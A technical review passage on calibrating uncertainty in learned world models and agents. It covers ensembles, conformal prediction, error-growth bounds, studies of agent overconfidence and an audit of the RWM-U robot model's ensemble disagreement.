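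Johnson and colleagues prove that a model separates the two correctly, which they call second-order calibration, if and only if its forecasts for pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense. Ordinary training on pairs is therefore sufficient with enough data and a large enough network. The forecasts also give error bars for a probability. If a model assigns a 20% chance to a pull toppling the Jenga tower, and a 4.25% chance to two pulls from identical towers both doing so, the variance of the true chance is 0.0425 − 0.04 = 0.0025, and its standard deviation is 5 percentage points. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true chance lies between 10% and 30% in at least three-quarters of such cases.

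Training on pairs works at any horizon. Two of the balloons from earlier, released in the same unknown wind, share their drift but not their gusts, so the covariance of their positions equals the part of the variance that comes from not knowing the wind. That part is 8% of the total after one step, 47% after 10 and 90% after 100. A model trained on such pairs could learn all three shares without an ensemble.

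Pairs are hard to collect outside a simulator. A simulator can return to a saved state and run again with different random numbers, but the friction between a real tower's blocks is never quite the same twice. What stays fixed between the two runs also determines what counts as ignorance. If somebody rebuilds the tower between runs, the friction changes and the model learns to treat it as chance. For events with only two possible outcomes, Johnson and colleagues show that a separate set of real pairs can give valid intervals even if the model is miscalibrated.

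### Belief states inside transformers

Pair training encourages a network to represent its uncertainty about hidden facts, and there is evidence that ordinary training can too. This uncertainty can be described by a belief state, which is the set of probabilities for everything hidden, given all observations so far.

For the balloon, a belief state consists of its position and a bell curve over the wind. Before launch, the standard deviation of the wind is 0.3 metres per step. After 100 observed steps it is 0.095, and the standard deviation of a position forecast 100 steps ahead falls from 31.6 metres to 13.8. The same belief state gives the correct forecast for every other horizon, because it includes the evidence about the wind that position alone leaves out. A network that computed all its forecasts from a correct belief state would be calibrated and consistent.

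Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, looked for such beliefs in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to predict the next symbol in sequences from a simple random process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. An ideal observer's beliefs about these states can be plotted as points in a triangle, and for Mess3 the points form a fractal. They then looked for a linear map, a weighted sum of the network's activations, that reproduced the beliefs. The result closely resembled the fractal, although the network was never given the hidden states.

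A linear readout shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. To test that, a researcher would have to shift the activations along the readout's directions and check that the network's predictions change to match the new belief. For example, in one case from C3, the video model generates a green object in the gripper out of nowhere, even though the probe, reading the model's activations, marks that region as uncertain.

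C3's probe is also a transformer rather than a weighted sum, so it can compute things that the video model never represented. This doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants the warning, but it weakens any claim that the video model itself represents its own uncertainty. Researchers can calculate the correct beliefs for Mess3 and compare, but they can't do this for a video of a kitchen, so the evidence there has to come from comparing stated probabilities with outcomes.

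### Agents that estimate their own success

Language-model agents can state their confidence in words, without a probe. An agent's estimate that it will finish a task is a forecast over dozens of steps, covering both its surroundings and its own later actions. (Whether language models can forecast world events is a separate question.)

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software tasks that required changes to several files. At various points, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. The table gives the average estimates. The last estimate is based on a review of the finished code.

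| Model | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three-quarters | After finishing | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Nearly all the estimates are too high, and they are inconsistent with each other. A calibrated forecaster's average estimate over the same 100 tasks would equal the actual success rate at every stage, whatever information it had. Claude's average falls from 58% to 17% during the work. This violates the martingale property, because anyone who knows the pattern can predict the revision.

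Confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop did not help predict failure. For all three models, estimates made before work began separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished code, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for GPT it lowered the estimates for good and bad code equally, so it added no information about which code would fail.

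Newer models have the same problem. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports average confidence of 77% halfway through long tasks, but a success rate of 31%. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they started command-line tasks, and all of them were overconfident. The gap between estimated and actual success was 13 percentage points for the best model, GLM-5.2, and 38 for the worst, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On harder tasks, the models' estimates fell by less than their success rates, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

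These models were not specifically trained to predict the outcome of a whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained an agent to do so. The agent, based on a 7-billion-parameter model, stated its confidence c at every step, and its training reward included 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected value of this term is highest when c equals the true chance of success given everything so far. If training reached that optimum, the martingale property would follow, because every step's report would be a correct probability for the same event.

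On simulated household tasks, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss in task success. But the trained confidence partly reflected simple cues. In a related experiment on recorded attempts, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output separated successes from failures better than the trained confidence did in two of three environments. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and output length, the trained confidence still helped separate successes from failures, while the untrained agent's confidence was close to useless.

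The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it tended to fail. It was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Recognising tasks that often fail is useful for deciding which jobs to hand to a person, but a robot in the middle of a plan needs to detect whether its current attempt is failing.

### Errors the readout has never seen

The main objection to this view is that a probe is also a learned model and can fail in the same situations as the model it reports on. Suppose every large error in the probe's training videos involved blur or a hidden object. If the video model then renders an unfamiliar glass jar sharply but moves it wrongly, nothing in the probe's training would lead it to report low confidence. A proper scoring rule favors calibrated probabilities only on the training data, and Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their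 theoretical guarantee does not extend beyond that data.

They replied with a test on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. They recorded 50 runs, ten for each of five changes: new background objects, altered lighting, more clutter, new target objects and a gripper with things attached. The ECE was 0.10, which they describe as only slightly worse than under familiar conditions. Under extreme lighting, the video model recoloured the scene to look like its training data, and the probe marked the recoloured areas as uncertain.

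This is evidence against the strongest form of the objection, because a probe whose confidence stayed high while the videos got worse would have had a much larger ECE. It is weaker evidence that C3 can detect unfamiliar scenes, because Mei and colleagues support that claim with heat maps and don't report the share of unfamiliar scenes C3 would catch at a given rate of false alarms. The 50 runs also came from one robot of the same type as in the training data, and most of the changes were easy to see. A heavier pot that looks the same would be a harder test, because the first image wouldn't show the change.

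Another reply is to retrain the probe whenever conditions change. ConfAL-WM does this, but it uses 6,248 episodes, a quarter of the whole collection, and somebody has to record them before the confidence is useful. Pair training has the same limit, because a network that has learned how much a second toss reveals about familiar coins may be wrong about a new kind of coin, and only tosses of that coin can show the error.

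## Fourth view: correct the reported uncertainty with observed outcomes

An ensemble, a direct forecaster or a probe used alone can be confidently wrong, and the error can go unnoticed until someone compares its estimates with outcomes. Supporters of the fourth view therefore trust an internal estimate only if it has been checked this way. Once outcomes are available, the source of the original estimate hardly matters. If only 60% of outcomes fall inside a model's 90% intervals, an engineer can widen the intervals until 90% do.

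The engineer can correct the error bars without knowing why the model was wrong. A forecast error combines chance, gaps in the data and the limits of the model's design, so error bars based on past errors allow for all three. For example, the model that can only express one bell curve keeps predicting the Jenga block at a height where it almost never is. After correction, its interval stretches from the table to the top of the tower, which is very wide but includes the heights where the block actually ends up. The correction also works on a model whose inner workings are secret, because it uses only forecasts and outcomes.

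### Relabelling a model's probabilities

One simple correction changes only the probabilities attached to a forecast. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, describe it for models that predict numbers. Suppose a model repeatedly names a point and gives a 95% chance that the outcome will fall below it, but only 80 of 100 outcomes do. The correction relabels that 95% as 80%. Doing the same at every level produces a map from stated to observed probability:

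R(p) = share of past outcomes below the point to which the model gave probability p.

If the model gives probability F(y) to an outcome at or below y, the corrected probability is R(F(y)). Kuleshov and colleagues fit R by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. For the overconfident drone model, R changes 97.7% to 84.1%, and with enough data the corrected forecast is exactly right.

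They tested the map on eight standard datasets. It reduced a neural network's calibration error on all eight, and each time the corrected network was better calibrated than an uncorrected ensemble of five. For a simple linear model, the error fell on six datasets and rose slightly on two. They fitted the map to the models' training data and saw no significant overfitting, but they recommend using separate data. Separate data matters more for a network that fits its training data very closely, because its errors on that data are much smaller than its errors on new data.

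A single correction map can't work for every horizon. The earlier drone model's standard deviations were twice the correct size at short horizons and half the correct size at long ones, but its one-sigma intervals still contained 67% of outcomes when all horizons were pooled. A map fitted to all its forecasts together would therefore leave those intervals almost unchanged.

### Recalibration inside a planning loop

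*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) made this correction part of an agent's training. The agent acts and records what happens. Part of this data trains the world model, and the rest fits the map. The agent then plans with the corrected model, and the cycle repeats.

In one test, they added the map to the probabilistic ensemble of Chua and colleagues and corrected each state variable separately at every simulated step. On the half-cheetah, the corrected version came close to the best possible performance after about 180,000 steps of experience, and they report that it needed half as much data as the original. To their knowledge, this was the most data-efficient method for the task as of 2019.

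A second test shows more clearly how calibration changes decisions. A program ordered 100 perishable products for a shop, planning five days ahead, and lost a point for every unit that spoiled and every unit of demand it couldn't meet. With the uncorrected model, 3,148 units spoiled and the shortage was 17,358 units. With the corrected model, the program ordered more, so spoilage rose to 7,466 units but the shortage fell to 9,327. The total loss fell from 20,506 points to 16,793.

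Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average value of a policy over the states the policy visits in the long run. This result has limited use for a planner, because a model that always predicted the policy's long-run mix of states, like the long-run drone model, would also be calibrated.

Correcting each step doesn't guarantee the right uncertainty at long range, either. The balloon model that redraws its ensemble member at every step already has a perfect one-step forecast, so the map has nothing to correct, yet the model's one-sigma coverage at step 100 is still 26%. Malik and colleagues' half-cheetah planner has the same weakness, because it draws each new state from one bell curve fitted to the whole ensemble, so a simulated future doesn't follow the same member from one step to the next.

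### Split conformal prediction

Recalibration maps become exact only with unlimited data. Split conformal prediction offers a guarantee with a limited number of recordings. Take the overconfident drone model and 99 recorded flights that played no part in its training:

1. For each flight, forecast the position four steps ahead, and divide the size of the error by the stated standard deviation. The result is the flight's score.
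2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest and call it q.
4. On the next flight, give the interval from q stated standard deviations below the forecast to q above it.

For a correct bell curve, q would be about 1.64. For the overconfident model it will be about 3.29, because its stated standard deviations are half the right size. The correction widens the model's 90% interval from ±1.42 metres, which contains only 59% of outcomes, to about ±2.85 metres, which contains 90%.

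To see why the 90th smallest is the right choice, add the next flight's score to the list, making 100. If nothing sets the new flight apart from the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in those cases it is no larger than q. In general, for a miss rate of α and n recorded flights, the right position in the sorted list is

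k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 flights was equally likely. It doesn't require normally distributed errors or an accurate model, although an inaccurate model will produce wide intervals. Successive moments of one flight are not exchangeable because their errors are correlated, so each flight contributes one score. The assumption also fails if the wind picks up after calibration or a planner starts choosing unusual actions. Weighted and adaptive versions of the method are designed to handle such changes.

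The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 flights that could have been recorded. For any particular set, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

### A band for ten horizons

The same 99 flights can provide a separate q for every horizon. This gives 90% coverage at each horizon, but a whole path may stay inside all ten intervals much less often.

A safe solution is to divide the allowed 10% miss rate among the horizons. If each of ten intervals misses at most 1% of the time, the chance that any of them misses is at most 10%, however the misses are related. Each interval then needs 99% coverage, and with 99 flights the formula gives position (99 + 1) × 0.99 = 99, the largest score. With 98 flights the formula still gives position 99, but there are only 98 scores, so ten horizons need at least 99 calibration trajectories. A hundred horizons need at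 least 999. Even if Singh's 20 non-overlapping stretches of robot data counted as exchangeable, they would be enough for only two horizons.

Splitting the budget also makes the band wide and erratic. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 99% interval is 57% wider than a 90% one. With 99 flights, the flight with the largest error at each horizon sets the band's width, so a single odd recording can distort the band.

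The split allows for the worst case, in which no two misses happen on the same flight. The drone's misses tend to occur on the same flights, and *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (2022) uses this pattern to narrow the band. A copula is a function that gives the probability that the errors at all horizons stay below chosen percentiles together. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes how to estimate the copula from past errors and then choose a level for each step so that the intervals cover the whole trajectory.

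If all ten steps use the same coverage level, that level must be 99% when misses never coincide and just under 99% when they are independent. For the drone it is about 98%, which makes the band about a tenth narrower than splitting the budget does. If one persistent cause made all ten errors rise and fall together, 90% at each step would be enough.

The earlier method, which takes the largest scaled error on each path, also benefits from clustering. Each path contributes one score, so a 90% band needs at least nine flights, however many horizons it covers.

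### Right on average, wrong in the case at hand

Suppose half of all flights are calm and half are windy, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 metre on calm flights and 3 metres on windy ones. If the model gives the same error bar every time, conformal prediction with a 90% target produces an interval of about ±3.84 metres. That interval contains nearly all the outcomes on calm flights and 80% on windy ones. The average is 90%, but an operator who launches in a strong wind has a 20% chance of an outcome outside the interval, twice the stated 10%.

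*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) also notes that the average coverage of joint regions for a whole path does not show how coverage varies from case to case. A guarantee for each case is hard to get from data because the exact situation rarely recurs, which leaves few repeated outcomes to count. It requires further assumptions about which situations are similar.

Error bars can be well calibrated on average without showing which predictions are more uncertain. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) gave a network's predictions random standard deviations, then applied Kuleshov and colleagues' map using 6,000 further examples. The random error bars became almost perfectly calibrated by the map's own measure. The map matches frequencies over the whole dataset, so intervals that are too wide make up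 for others that are too narrow.

Levi and colleagues propose a stricter test, which requires the average squared error to equal σ² among all cases with the same reported standard deviation σ. Their random error bars clearly fail it. A model that always outputs the same σ can still pass, so they also report how much σ varies.

The map can still be a good correction when the original error bars contain useful information. Levi and colleagues tested a detector that outlines objects in road scenes. Its error bars were somewhat too narrow, but they were generally wider where the errors were larger. Multiplying them by a single factor between 1.1 and 1.2 reduced the average gap between stated and actual error from 13–25% to 5–8%, depending on the coordinate. The full map reduced it to 4–13%. Neither correction can distinguish calm days from windy ones if the model's original error bars are the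 same for both.

### CondUQ: separate error bars for easy and hard predictions

A second network can learn to make that distinction. In *CondUQ*, Wang, Wang and Zhan (2026) train one to sort predictions into groups with similar errors, then use held-out data to fit a separate error distribution to each group. They test the method on LeWM, a world model that predicts latent states from images and actions, in a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface.

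LeWM predicted five steps ahead, with five video frames per step, and a decoder read the block's angle from each predicted latent state. The sorting network received all five latent states and assigned the rollout to one of 12 groups. Nobody labelled rollouts as easy or hard. One part of the training loss favoured groups whose errors followed a bell curve, and a second part favoured spreading the rollouts over many groups. When Wang and colleagues removed the second part, eight groups stayed empty and one received 78% of the rollouts.

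At the fifth step, the standard deviation of the angle error was 6.12° in the group with the smallest first-step errors and 99.48° in the group with the largest. Random guesses would give about 104°, so the forecasts in the worst group contained almost no information about which way the block was facing. A single error bar for all rollouts would not show this difference.

The errors grew over the five steps and were positively correlated. CondUQ fits each group's errors at all five steps jointly, so an engineer can calculate the chance that a whole path stays within given limits. These calculations are least reliable in the worst group, where the errors did not follow a bell curve closely.

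The main weakness is how Wang and colleagues divided the data. They cut 95,000 trajectories into 8 million windows of 35 frames each, then used about 80% of each trajectory's windows for training and the rest for calibration. With about 84 windows per trajectory, many must overlap, so the calibration errors resemble the training errors more than errors on a new trajectory would. Wang and colleagues also judge the groups by the shape and spread of their errors, which doesn't test coverage on new trajectories. They leave unfamiliar conditions to future work.

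Conformal prediction could guarantee coverage within each group. With the sorting network fixed, an engineer could record new trajectories, take one rollout from each, and compute a separate quantile for each group. If these trajectories are exchangeable with future ones, every group gets 90% coverage. But each group needs enough trajectories of its own, and the guarantee still applies to the average over a group, not to each rollout in it.

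### Predicting the chance of staying safe

Some decisions depend on the probability of one event, such as whether a car will still be on the track 60 frames from now. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) predicts such probabilities from camera images. Its predictors were tested on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a Donkey Car, a small physical vehicle that counts as safe while it stays in the right-hand lane. Some of the predictors go directly from images to a probability. Others use a world model to forecast the future situation and then judge whether it is safe.

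They correct the probabilities in two stages. The first stage fits a map from stated to observed probability on separate data, much as Kuleshov and colleagues do. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, before and after this stage for one predictor of each type.

| System and horizon | Direct predictor | World-model predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 60 frames | 7.2 → 0.8 | 1.4 → 0.1 |
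| Racing car, 120 frames | 13.5 → 0.9 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Racing car, 180 frames | 13.9 → 0.9 | 5.2 → under 0.1 |
| Donkey Car, 30 frames | 6.6 → 2.9 | 6.6 → 0.4 |
| Donkey Car, 60 frames | 18.1 → 6.1 | 12.3 → 7.4 |
| Donkey Car, 90 frames | 28.0 → 7.5 | 22.1 → 14.6 |

For the simulated car, the error after correction was below 1 percentage point at every horizon. For the physical car, the remaining error grew with the horizon, and at 90 frames the corrected world-model predictor was off by almost 15 points on average. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. Mao and colleagues collected 60,000 samples for calibration alone with the simulated racing car, while people had to label more than 10,000 images by hand for the physical car.

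The second stage puts a margin around the corrected probability. Mao and colleagues sort the forecasts into bins of similar probability and draw many random samples from each bin. For each sample, they compare the average forecast with the share of cases that turned out safe. They use the conformal formula, with α = 0.05, to choose a margin that contains 95% of these gaps.

On test data, the margins contained the actual gap in 96.2% of cases for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart and pole, and 98.5% for the Donkey Car. The average margins were 9.2, 4.1 and 6.3 percentage points. With the racing car's average margin, a forecast of 80% becomes a range from 71% to 89%.

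The range describes a group of forecasts, not the current one. In a bin where 80% of cases are safe, half could have a 100% chance of staying safe and the other half a 60% chance. The second half would be at serious risk even though the bin's average lies well inside the range. Mao and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to bin averages and is relative to a fixed dataset. Drawing more samples from a bin adds no new trajectories, so it can't show whether that dataset was typical.

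### Does an outside correction count as self-calibration?

A world model corrected this way is not self-calibrated in the strict sense, because its own probabilities are as wrong as before and the correction comes from a separate record of past errors. Malik and colleagues' agent comes closer, because it refits the recalibration map in every cycle using its own experience, without a person's help. It is reasonable to call that whole system self-calibrated, but not the world model inside it.

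Correcting each horizon separately also doesn't make forecasts consistent across horizons. The long-run drone model is already calibrated at every horizon, so a correction leaves it unchanged and still inconsistent. A correction can even introduce an inconsistency. The overconfident drone model's forecasts are consistent with each other, and they would remain so if an engineer doubled every standard deviation. But if limited data lead the engineer to multiply the standard deviation by 2.0 at two steps and by 1.8 at four, chaining two of the corrected two-step forecasts gives a variance of 3.00, while the corrected four-step forecast has a variance of 2.43. Conformal intervals can't be chained at all, because an interval doesn't give the probabilities of the positions inside it.

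Correcting the one-step model and then rolling it out, as Malik and colleagues do, keeps the forecasts consistent but can leave the distant ones far too narrow. To keep the forecasts consistent and also make the distant ones wide enough, an engineer would have to correct the simulated futures themselves. For the balloon, this means giving each future its own constant drift and fitting the spread of the drifts to past errors, which would correct every horizon at once. But the engineer would first have to work out that the model is missing a steady wind, and the main attraction of this view was that nobody needs to know why the model is wrong.

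## Does one-step uncertainty grow into the right long-range uncertainty?

An accurate one-step forecast can lead to very different errors at step 100, because some systems shrink small errors over time and others magnify them. The right long-range uncertainty therefore depends on both the system and the model.

### How errors grow

Suppose a model's prediction of the next state is never off by more than ε. Suppose also that the real system turns a difference of d between two states into a difference of at most L × d one step later. If a rollout is off by e(h) after h steps, the next step stretches that error by at most L, and the model adds a new error of at most ε:

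e(h + 1) ≤ L e(h) + ε.

A rollout from the exact current state starts with no error. Its error is then at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Summing this series gives

e(h) ≤ ε(1 − L^h) / (1 − L),

or hε when L is exactly 1.

The hovering drone has an L of 0.9, because it closes a tenth of its distance from the mark at every step. When L is below 1, the error levels off at ε/(1 − L). For the balloon, L is 1 and the errors add up. In an unstable system such as a balanced pole, L is above 1 and every error grows even if no new error is added. The table gives the largest possible error when ε is 1 centimetre.

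| Steps ahead | Drone (L = 0.9) | Balloon (L = 1) | Unstable system (L = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 50 | 9.9 cm | 50 cm | 12 m |
| 100 | 10 cm | 1 m | 1.4 km |

Real errors stop growing once they are as large as the range of possible states, and at that point the forecast is no better than a guess. So nobody would see an error of 1.4 kilometres in a laboratory.

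The bound describes the worst case, in which all the errors add up in the same direction. It also requires ε to hold at every state the rollout visits. After the first step, the model generates those states itself, but a check against recordings measures ε only at recorded states.

An ensemble's disagreement at step 50 usually estimates ε, the new error that step 50 adds, rather than e(50), the error that has built up since the start. Much of the trouble with the first view comes from using an estimate of ε as an estimate of e(50).

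### The logarithmic horizon

In a chaotic system, the stretching factor varies from place to place. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run average rate at which a tiny difference grows, so an initial error e₀ becomes about e₀ × e^(λh) after h steps. It reaches a tolerance τ after

h = ln(τ / e₀) / λ

steps. At a growth rate of 0.1 per step, an error takes 46 steps to rise from 0.001 to 0.1. Starting with a tenth of that error buys only 23 more steps, and so does each further tenfold improvement.

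This calculation counts only the initial error. If the model starts from the exact state but can add an error of 0.001 at every step, the worst-case error reaches 0.1 after about 24 steps instead of 46.

*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) derives a similar law for equivariant models, which have a symmetry of the world built into them. Rotating a table with a robot and a block on it by 90 degrees also rotates the result of a push by 90 degrees, and an equivariant model's forecast rotates in the same way. The paper proves that when the model and the real physics share such a symmetry exactly, the forecast error at any given horizon is the same in every orientation. Measuring the error in one orientation therefore gives the error in all the others, though that error may be large.

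When the symmetry is only approximate, the errors in two orientations can differ more and more over time. Wang bounds the difference between them, though not the size of either, by adding up small mismatches just as the bound above adds up ε. Wang's bound grows exponentially if λ is positive and linearly if λ is zero, and it levels off if λ is negative. Wang also constructs a case that reaches the exponential bound, so no slower rate can be proved in general.

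Another theorem in the paper bounds how fast a small error can grow inside the learned model. The method computes an upper limit on λ, and hence a guaranteed horizon, using only the model's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. The guarantee works best for systems that stretch and squeeze in consistent directions everywhere. On the standard example of such a system, the limit was 1.17 to 1.26 times the true exponent across ten learned networks.

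On the Hénon map, a simple chaotic system without that regularity, the limit was about three times the true exponent. A built-in diagnostic detected the problem, so the method issued no certificate and fell back on a statistical estimate. It did the same on the Lorenz system, the 40-variable Lorenz-96 system, and Acrobot, a standard control task with a two-link pendulum. Wang reports that the fallback estimate was not always safe. So far the guarantee is useful only for unusually regular systems.

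Wang's measured growth rates, which come without a guarantee, are more informative. For the Lorenz system, three learned models had growth exponents of 0.895, 0.919 and 0.977, against a true value of about 0.906. On Lorenz-96, a network with the system's symmetry built in closely matched all 40 exponents. An ordinary network trained on the same data had similar one-step accuracy but overestimated the largest exponent by a factor of about three, so a one-step accuracy test can miss a large mistake about how quickly errors will grow. With 28 variables or fewer, the two networks did about equally well.

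Wang also tested how that mistake affects an agent that can check the true state only a limited number of times. An agent that timed its checks by the better exponent exceeded its error tolerance on 10% of steps, in the median of 20 runs. With the same forecasts but the inflated exponent, it checked too often, ran out of checks early, and exceeded the tolerance on 63% of steps.

An accurate exponent can still give the wrong horizon, because errors do not grow at the long-run rate from the start. On Acrobot, the measured horizon was 93% of the calculated one when the tolerance was loose, but 42% when it was strict. The calculated horizon was about twice the best planning length. Planning 41 steps ahead solved the task in 67% of trials, while planning 164 or more steps ahead never solved it.

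*Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks* (Wang, 2026) examines how long an agent can rely on a learned 3D model before it has to look again. The model's error-growth exponent was about 0.07 per step, a rate at which an error doubles in ten steps. The usable horizon was only two or three steps, about a tenth of the horizon that the exponent suggested.

A fresh observation reduces the starting error almost to zero, so the exponent has very little to magnify. The forecast stops being useful because of the new error added at each step. The final method therefore ignores the exponent. It measures rollout errors on separate data, takes a high percentile at each horizon, and stops where that percentile exceeds the tolerance. A plain conformal horizon, based only on past errors, did equally well on all three test splits. Wang also tried giving the agent only partial observations, which leave a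 starting error for the exponent to magnify, but found no clear advantage even then.

The exponent also depends on the states used to measure it. When Wang ran the predictor on its own outputs instead of real trajectories, the estimate rose from 0.07 to about 3.5, meaning differences grew 33-fold per step. Wang treats this as an artefact of the unfamiliar states the predictor had reached, but those are also the states where a planner most needs a warning.

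### An audit of RWM-U

Singh examined what went wrong in RWM-U, the four-legged robot's world model whose disagreement was far too small. The model is a recurrent network that reads 32 steps of body measurements and actions, then predicts what follows. Five small output networks, or heads, each predict the next state, and their disagreement sets the reward penalty.

Singh rebuilt the model from the published descriptions and confirmed that its losses and gradients matched those of the released code exactly. Singh first tested the training method. RWM-U's predecessor, RWM, learned from errors along its own rollouts as well as from single steps, and its developers claimed this improved long forecasts. Singh trained models both ways, holding out each of the ten recorded episodes once. At 368 steps, the models trained on single steps had 5.9 times the error of those trained on rollouts, and rollout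 training had the lower error on all ten episodes. At one step, single-step training was slightly better, though not consistently across episodes.

A model can thus roll its forecasts forward one step at a time and still learn from distant outcomes. This weakens the second view's case against rollouts, at least for the size of the errors.

The uncertainty did much worse. The disagreement ranked errors well, but its one-sigma coverage at 100 steps was only 4.6%. Singh traced the low coverage to three causes.

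The disagreement was already too small at the first step, before any error could build up, with one-sigma coverage of 16%. In the released model, the average squared error was 174 times what the spread implied. Even with five separately trained networks, it was 2.6 times what the spread implied, although that figure comes from only four trajectories. One likely reason is model inadequacy, which disagreement can't measure.

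Each member also shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so the heads can differ only in how they use the same internal summary. If the shared part has lost some information about the robot's motion, none of the heads can recover it. Replacing the shared network with separately trained ones improved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps by a factor of 1.8 across 20 trajectories. The separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so some of this gain may come from their size.

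The shortfall grew with the horizon because the released code averages the heads' predictions at each step and feeds that average back to all of them. In the balloon example, every ensemble member would start each prediction from the same average position. Their wind estimates differ by 0.3 metres per step, so their predictions would differ by 0.3 metres at every step, even though by step 100 the unknown wind alone makes the position uncertain by 30 metres.

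When Singh changed the rollout so that each ensemble member continued from its own predictions, the released model's coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The change closed about three-quarters of the gap between spread and error on a logarithmic scale, enough to reduce a 16-fold shortfall in spread to a twofold one. The table shows the effect of the same change on other ensembles.

| Ensemble, with each member rolled out separately | One-sigma coverage at 100 steps | Independent trajectories |
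|---|---|---|
| Released RWM-U model | 33% | 20 |
| Singh's rebuilt model, five heads on one network | 42% | 20 |
| Three separately trained networks | 48% | 20 |
| Five separately trained networks | 60% | 4 |

None reaches 68%, and the evidence is weakest for the best result. The released code also has another rollout for training policies, which uses one member per simulated environment. Singh did not test it, so the 4.6% may not describe the penalties applied during policy training.

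### A loss that favours zero variance

Each head also outputs a standard deviation σ, which is supposed to represent the randomness of the robot's motion. RWM-U found that σ stayed low and concluded that there was little randomness. Singh found that the loss could also explain the low σ.

During training, the released code draws a random prediction from the bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then squares its distance from the true value y. Averaged over the draws, the loss is

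(μ − y)² + σ².

The σ² term can only add to the loss, so the loss is lowest when σ is zero, no matter how random the motion is. The likelihood loss in the standard probabilistic ensemble does not have this flaw.

To check this, Singh trained the same kind of output on artificial data whose known noise was 25 times larger in some places than in others. With the released loss, the predicted noise was 22 times too small and did not follow the true pattern. With the likelihood loss, which the released code includes but doesn't use, the predicted noise averaged 98% of the true level. In the released model, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error.

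RWM-U's reward penalty uses only the disagreement, so a collapsed σ does not affect it. But the standard formula for total uncertainty adds σ to the disagreement, and a collapsed σ would add almost nothing.

### Rescaling each horizon

Multiplying the disagreement by a separate factor for each horizon can correct for both the shortfall at step one and its later growth. Singh fitted these factors for the released model on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, rotating through all ten. One-sigma coverage was within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon.

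Two-sigma coverage at 100 steps was 84%, below the target of 95%. Very large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts, and stretching the curve doesn't change its shape. A planner that has to keep the risk of a fall below 1% needs to know how often these large errors occur.

The released model's developers did not record which data they used, so it may have trained on the same ten episodes. Singh therefore repeated the test with models that had not trained on them. Each case was a single held-out stretch at a single horizon. The rescaled error bars were close to the target in 72 of 180 cases, too few to pass under a rule fixed in advance. But when Singh pooled all the stretches, coverage at 100 steps was 67%, because error bars that were too wide on some stretches nearly offset those that were too narrow on others.

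The audit covers one robot, one gait and at most 20 independent trajectories, and its dataset is 0.13% of the size of the original developers' dataset. Singh trained no policy, so the audit can't show how much the faulty scale harms a robot's behaviour. The audit is also a single-author preprint. The finding about the loss follows from a short calculation and probably holds for any model trained with the same loss, but the exact correction factors may apply only to this model.

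### When disagreement falls and the error does not

RWM-U's disagreement grew too slowly. In the Dreamer-type models that Berger and colleagues studied, it could fall while the forecast got worse.

They trained agents on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah run, hopping, and running on two legs. They used two versions of the recurrent latent model, one with continuous latent states and one with discrete categories, and made five training runs of a million steps for each task. Five additional networks learned to predict the next latent state, and the disagreement among their predictions was the uncertainty estimate.

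From each run, Berger and colleagues selected the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, as examples of familiar and unfamiliar situations. They generated ten imagined 50-step rollouts from each state and compared the decoded body positions with those the simulator produced from the same actions.

When forecasts started from familiar states, disagreement stayed low while the position error grew. When they started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the familiar level, while the error kept accumulating. A robot that used disagreement as an alarm would have been warned at the start of an unfamiliar case, but the warning would have stopped soon afterwards, when its forecast was worse.

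The decoder's imperfections can't explain the growing error. When the model received a new image before each prediction, the same decoder gave accurate positions from familiar starting states, and the error from unfamiliar ones shrank as more images arrived.

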